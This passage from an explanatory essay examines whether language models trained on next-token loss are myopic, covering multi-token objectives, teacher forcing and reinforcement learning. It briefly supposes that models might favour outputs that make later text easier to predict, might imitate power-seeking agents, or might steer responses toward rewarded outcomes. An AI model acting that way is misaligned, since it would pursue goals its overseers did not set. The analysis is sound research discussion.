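The learned summary improved most scores, but next-token training still scored higher on GSM8K, and the difference on MATH is smaller than the reported standard error. These errors may also leave out variation between training runs. Many are exactly zero on the multiple-choice tests, which would be expected if the researchers repeated only the evaluation. At three billion parameters, the method gained 2.6 points on GSM8K but roughly matched next-token training on MATH and MBPP. Another form of multi-token prediction, from the AI company DeepSeek, scored higher than the method on four of six tests at that size. Training the right-to-left model also roughly doubles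 the total computation, and the researchers did not give next-token training the same amount.

### Looking ahead before writing

In the method of Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, the model rehearses several later tokens before it writes the next one. At a chosen position i, it takes its final hidden state and adds it to the input as an extra element, without turning it into a token. It repeats this until it has τ extra elements. In a final pass, these elements exchange information in both directions, and element j predicts token i+j. The model then writes its next token using the first element. If S is the set of chosen positions,

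L = next-token loss − sum of log p(token i+j | tokens 1 to i, all τ extra elements at i) over i in S and j = 1 to τ

The extra elements cannot see the true later tokens, so they can't use the path-star shortcut. They take the model's own hidden states as input instead of the true tokens, so an error on token i+3 can propagate back through the extra elements for tokens i+2 and i+1 and into the shared layers. Teacher forcing blocks this route through earlier predictions.

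Noci and colleagues compared the method with next-token training and with a control that adds meaningless pause tokens to give the network more room to compute. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Next-token | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA, logic questions | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

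The gain was largest on full Sudoku and small on the maze. Some of it may come from additional computation, despite the pause-token control. A transformer processes pause tokens in parallel, but latent lookahead on full Sudoku uses 70 extra elements, each of which depends on the ones before it. Since the method changes both the loss and the amount of sequential computation, this comparison can't separate their effects.

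### With and without the tokens in between

The new objectives do more than strengthen the later-token gradients of ordinary training. Take a state at position i and a later token j+1. The two kinds of loss are

ordinary loss at position j: −log p(token j+1 | tokens 1 to j)

multi-token loss at position i: −log p(token j+1 | tokens 1 to i)

The ordinary loss trains the state at i to help with a later prediction that the model makes after seeing the tokens in between, whereas the multi-token loss trains it to support the same prediction without them. The model can learn something from either loss that it does not learn from the other.

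In the path-star task, the intermediate tokens reveal the answer, so the ordinary loss does little to train a model to find the path early, while the multi-token loss does train it to do so. By contrast, the ordinary loss is enough in RRXOR, where two random bits are followed by a third that shows whether they differ. It trains the model to keep the first bit, because predicting the third requires both earlier bits. Training the model to predict the third bit right after the first does not help, because the third is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The Belief State Transformer's loss also trains the model to keep the first bit, because a model given the first and third bits can work out the second only if its forward state has kept the first.

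A record of Marta's profession is closer to the RRXOR case, because it is mainly useful after the nurse's shout. A model can therefore prepare a lot of information for later tokens and still fail the path-star task.

The difference may also explain why predicting further ahead can reduce accuracy. Mahajan and colleagues trained eight-billion-parameter models to predict the next token and one random token from a window of later text. As the window grew from 4 to 12 to 32 tokens, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 72.2% to 71.0% to 56.4%, compared with 73.6% when the extra target was always the token after next. Most words that far ahead depend on text that is not yet in the model's input, so much of the extra training signal is noise. Training to predict which tokens appear anywhere in a 100-token window gave 71.4% on GSM8K, better than training on the token after next, but only 66.2% on ARC-Easy.

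## What it means to say a model is trained only on the next token

The newer objectives change what each position has to predict. The LessWrong exchange was about ordinary pre-training, and there the phrase "trained on the next token" covered four different claims:

- Every gradient starts at some next-token loss.
- Training optimises each hidden state for its own next token.
- Training keeps whatever a state computes because it lowers a next-token loss somewhere.
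- The trained model therefore cares only about the next token.

Every gradient in ordinary pre-training starts at a next-token loss, because the total loss contains no other terms. Developers often also shrink the weights slightly at each step, but this shrinking doesn't depend on the text. If they add another loss, such as multi-token prediction, the model is no longer trained only on the next token.

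Training optimises the last layer's output at each position only for that position's next token. In the layers below, each state also receives gradients from the losses at later positions, through the chain rule. The small myopia gap in GPT-2 doesn't change this, because ordinary training still includes those gradients.

The claim that everything a state computes lowers some loss is only loosely true, and it fits weights better than states, because training adjusts weights according to their effect on the total loss. Circuit sharing can make a feature appear at positions where it may not help any prediction, as with some discs in Othello. Training also puts little pressure on the model to remove a harmless computation. Finding a feature in a state therefore doesn't prove that the feature helps the model predict something.

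The claim that a model cares only about the next token is a conclusion about the finished network drawn from how it was trained. Many different networks could make nearly the same predictions on the training texts and behave differently elsewhere. "Caring about the next token" is also ambiguous when a model generates text, since there is then no true next token and no loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that people often conflate this phase with training. During generation, a model might continue to give each token the probability it would have in human text, or it might favor tokens that lead to text it can predict easily. The LessWrong user who asked chatbots for random letters was looking for the second tendency. Pre-training rewards only the first, and the origin of the gradients doesn't establish that a model has either.

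### A sum and its terms

The critic argued that a sum need not be the same kind of thing as its parts. A small example supports this as far as hidden states are concerned. Suppose two predictions depend on a single number h, with losses

ℓ_1 = h², ℓ_2 = (h − 2)²

The first loss is lowest at h = 0 and the second at h = 2, but their sum is lowest at h = 1. Training on the sum therefore does not optimise h for either prediction alone, even though both terms are ordinary prediction losses.

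But the sum still measures prediction error. Adding the losses makes training compromise between predictions, without giving the model an interest in anything else. The critic's "activation optimizer" remark was a separate warning against reading motives into a description of training. That warning applies equally to the defender's claim about what models care about and to anyone who concludes from the gradients from later tokens that a model cares about the distant future.

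The defender answered that usefulness for later predictions is still only a means to next-token prediction. This is correct about pre-training, but we can infer little from it about what the network computes. The same losses could have produced a network that records Marta's profession, one that works out the end of her story in advance, or one that does neither. The answer is stronger for outputs, because of teacher forcing.

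### Three meanings of "myopic"

The LessWrong post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three properties that have been called myopia. A model is cognitively myopic if it doesn't consider the future at all. Pre-training discourages this because thinking ahead can improve the immediate prediction, as when predicting the next move in a chess game. A model has value or prediction myopia if it values only the accuracy of its next prediction. According to the post, pre-training doesn't produce this either, because gradients flow through attention and reinforce earlier computation that helps later predictions. The post argues that pre-training does encourage the third property, consequence-blindness, which means choosing outputs without regard to their effect on what comes next.

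Confusing these properties has led to disputes in which both sides were right. In another LessWrong thread, one user showed that GPT-3 preferred "a" when the next noun was "tiger" and "an" when it was "orangutan", and took this as evidence against myopia. A commenter replied that the loss on the article alone rewards the right choice. The choice shows that the model uses information about the coming noun, but not that it gave up any accuracy on the article to improve a later prediction.

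A commenter on the myopia post proposed a simple model that keeps the three properties apart. The data are triples (x, y, z), and the model has three parts:

s = f(x)

guess at y = g1(s)

guess at z = g2(s, true y)

Here f stands for the inner layers and g1 for the last layer. If predicting y requires some information about z, as choosing an article depends on the noun after it, f will learn to anticipate z. The errors on both y and z train f, so if s can hold only limited information, training may reduce accuracy on y for a larger gain on z. But training doesn't push g1 to distort its prediction of y, because g2 receives the true y whatever g1 predicts.

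The sacrifice occurs only when a model is short of capacity, as the commenter acknowledged when asked about a model with unlimited capacity. The low local bonus suggests that the sacrifice is small in GPT-2. The post itself offers two pieces of evidence that models compute things for later use. First, research shows that models retrieve facts about the Eiffel Tower as soon as its name appears, although the next word is probably "is". But other texts continue with "in Paris", so direct learning could have produced the same habit. Second, an informal experiment compared four ordinary and four myopic transformers of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopic training reduced performance only slightly at the smallest size and more as the models grew, which agrees with the Pythia results. The post gives no figures and cautions against treating the experiment as strong evidence.

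Teacher forcing makes a model consequence-blind. Suppose the training stories continue after the first "Marta" with "yawned" or "laughed" equally often, and the stories with "yawned" are easier to predict from then on. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives "yawned" 0.9 and "laughed" 0.1, its average loss rises to 1.20. Its later predictions get no easier, because half of the stories still continue with "laughed". One LessWrong commenter wrote that a model's inner activations affect its later losses during training, while its output affects only the loss on that output.

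### The "1-token reasoner"

The same distinction resolves much of the disagreement between two LessWrong users, habryka and dxu, in their dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*. habryka argued that language models learn "1-token reasoning", and at first supported this partly by claiming that gradients from later tokens reach only some of the weights used at earlier ones. A reader objected that the gradient from each prediction flows back to all the earlier tokens whose information the model used, however far back. habryka accepted the correction and replaced the passage with the narrower, correct point that teacher forcing blocks any gradient through the model's own predicted tokens.

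In the comments, habryka still wrote of "cross-token optimization that currently isn't happening". It does happen across hidden states, through attention, but not across outputs. habryka's proposal for a "2-token reasoner" shows how easily the two are confused. One version would train the model on the joint loss of two tokens, which adds nothing new if the target is the true text. Training would change only if the model continued from its own first token and the score depended on that continuation. habryka also saw a paper on four-token prediction as a version of the idea, but another user replied that the paper only adds a training objective. Its extra heads also predict the true text, so they don't train the model to choose one output for its effect on the next.

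Another commenter on the dialogue illustrated what could go wrong if training rewarded predictable output. Given "Once upon a time, there was a", OpenAI's davinci-002 wrote 32 tokens about a little girl with a special gift, with a total log-probability of −35.3. The word "a" repeated 32 times scored −23.5, so the repetition was about 130,000 times more probable than that exact story. Yet the first repeated "a" was about a thousand times less probable than "little". A model trained to produce predictable text would learn to output an improbable first token if it made the later tokens easy enough to predict. habryka replied that the proposal would keep the true text as the target, so the repetition would count as wrong. This avoids the problem only because the score then depends on matching the true text, not on the probability the model assigns to its own output.

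dxu's main objection concerned the data. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, has a network that outputs probabilities for the immediate next move. It learns these from the results of a search over 800 positions, so dxu expected a single pass of the network to involve some looking ahead, despite the local objective. habryka agreed that a model may have to imitate a search within one pass, but thought that pre-training gives it no feedback on how to use a long series of its own outputs. Repeating the statement of a problem might stop it from dropping out of the context window, for example. If human authors don't do this, a model that imitates them won't learn to do it either, however much it would help. habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach the habit.

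### When outputs do affect training

The argument for consequence-blindness assumes that the training text doesn't depend on the model. This becomes less true as chatbot output enters pre-training data. People publish some responses and discard others, so a later model learns from text that an earlier model wrote and people selected. The text is still fixed within one training run, so no gradient rewards steering it. The selection acts from one generation of models to the next. The myopia post adds that it is unclear what a model should output when its own predictions affect the text it is predicting.

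Training a model on an objective that ignores the consequences of its outputs does not guarantee that the model will ignore them too. The commenter who gave the causal description also wrote that training incentives don't strictly constrain what a model computes. A model could in principle come to favour outputs that make its later predictions easier, though the commenter knew of no convincing argument that it would. A more ordinary way for a model to produce goal-directed text is imitation. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that a model that learns to predict power-seeking agents may reproduce their behaviour. The text can then have the same effects as if the plans were the model's own, even though they belong to the people or characters it imitates.

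Developers can also let outputs affect the loss while keeping the next token as the target. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out some reasoning before each prediction and receives a reward if it then predicts the true token. habryka had described almost the same setup in the dialogue. The reasoning is the model's own output and affects the reward only through the prediction, so the model learns to choose outputs for their consequences even though it trains only on next-token prediction.

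### Rewards for whole responses

Reinforcement learning on whole responses makes the consequences of outputs part of the objective. The model writes a response y to a prompt x, and a person, a program or another model gives it a reward R(y). Training raises the average reward J, whose gradient in the basic method is

∇J = average of [R(y) × sum of ∇log p(y_i | x, y_1 to y_(i−1)) over all i]

The average is over responses the model itself writes. The reward for the whole response multiplies the gradient for every token in it, so an early token gets credit for what the model wrote after it.

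In the example of Marta, suppose that responses with "yawned" go on to earn a reward of 1 and those with "laughed" earn 0. If p is the probability of "yawned", the average reward is also p, so training pushes p from 0.5 towards 1. How often either word occurs in human stories no longer matters. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the starting model, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The best odds are then

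new odds = old odds × e^((difference in reward)/β)

With β = 0.5, the odds of "yawned" rise from 1:1 to about 7.4:1, a probability of 0.88. Pre-training on the same stories would have kept the probability at 0.5.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports on models first trained on examples that included long, step-by-step solutions. During reinforcement learning, the models wrote longer responses more and more often, until they consistently produced correct ones that resembled those solutions. The first words of a long solution don't answer the question, but they are useful for what they lead to. Next-token training reproduces long solutions about as often as they occur in the data, while reinforcement learning can make them the usual response. This fits habryka's guess that a little reinforcement learning would help models use long reasoning,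 but these models already had such reasoning in their training data, whereas habryka's example was a habit that the data lacked.

Rewarding a model for the consequences of its outputs doesn't establish its motives, any more than training it on next-token loss does. The model may have acquired a general aim, or only a set of habits that earned rewards in training.

### Whether chatbots steer their text

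In the LessWrong exchange, the defender claimed that chatbots trained with human feedback steer their text towards an outcome, while pre-trained models don't. Besides the poems that drift back into rhyme, he gave the example of a user who half succeeds in getting a chatbot to tell an offensive joke. The response starts like a joke, then drops the joke and lectures the user.

A few months later, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) provided the first systematic evidence by comparing pre-trained models with chatbots, which were versions of those models trained on human feedback. The chatbots were worse at predicting text, even text from chat datasets, and further next-token training on the same kind of text did not close the gap. They were more confident on their own output, where their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7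 for the pre-trained models. When Li, Shi and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of a chatbot's responses on average. Many responses shared several long passages in the same order, with different text in between.

Li and colleagues regard these passages as an implicit blueprint that lets a model anticipate where its response is going. A linear probe on a late layer also predicted tokens up to three positions beyond the next one more accurately in a chatbot than in a pre-trained model. But any probe does better on predictable text, and the pre-trained model's states were better at predicting the chatbot's text than the chatbot's states were at predicting the pre-trained model's. This suggests that much of the difference lies in the text. The same passages can also recur without the model choosing earlier words in order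 to reach them.

More recent work questions how much of this comes from reinforcement learning. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens:

branching factor = e^(average entropy per token)

Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. In one series of models writing stories, supervised fine-tuning on sample responses lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35. Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation each then lowered it only to 2.17. About 90% of the reduction came from fine-tuning, which normally uses teacher forcing and the ordinary next-token loss. The proportions vary between models. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, preference optimisation reduced the branching factor more than fine-tuning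 did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%.

Pre-trained models also narrow their options as they write. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both pre-trained and post-trained models. They attribute the fall to the model's conditioning on its own growing output. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a related pattern in a task that asks models for random samples. As a model's own output accumulated, its hidden states explained more of the variation in what came next, up to nearly 80% for a Llama model and almost all of it for a Qwen model. A model can therefore settle into a course without any reward for completing it.

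Pre-trained models sometimes plan as well. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that promote a later token. They counted a feature as planning if suppressing it changed the next token and some of the tokens in between, and removed the later token. They could classify the instruction-tuned version's method on 24 of 60 programming problems it had solved. It planned on 13 and chose each token as it went along on 11. The pre-trained version solved 7 of the 13 problems that involved planning and all 11 that did not.

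In one failure, the pre-trained version had features for both the right continuation of a formula and a wrong one. When the feature for the wrong one was suppressed, the model wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The comparison favours the tuned version, since they chose only problems that it could solve. Their definition of planning also requires the feature to affect the next token, so the loss on that token could have helped to form the feature.

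Reinforcement learning seems to choose among continuations that the pre-trained model already offers. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that this training doesn't have to discover good behaviour from scratch. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reasoning written after reinforcement learning was about as predictable to the pre-trained model as reasoning written before it, while reasoning written after supervised fine-tuning or distillation was markedly less predictable. The changes were concentrated in a small number of critical tokens. A few tokens can redirect a whole response, so small changes in probability can still steer it strongly.

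The defender was therefore right that post-trained models converge more strongly on particular kinds of response, but the difference is one of degree, and fine-tuning on examples may explain much of it. His examples of drifting back to rhyme or to a lecture suggest a more specific test. Researchers could take the same model before and after reinforcement learning, force its response off course partway through, and measure how often each version returns to the outcome that earned rewards. The experiments with random tokens come closest to this test, but they measured how quickly the options narrowed again, not whether the text returned to its earlier course.
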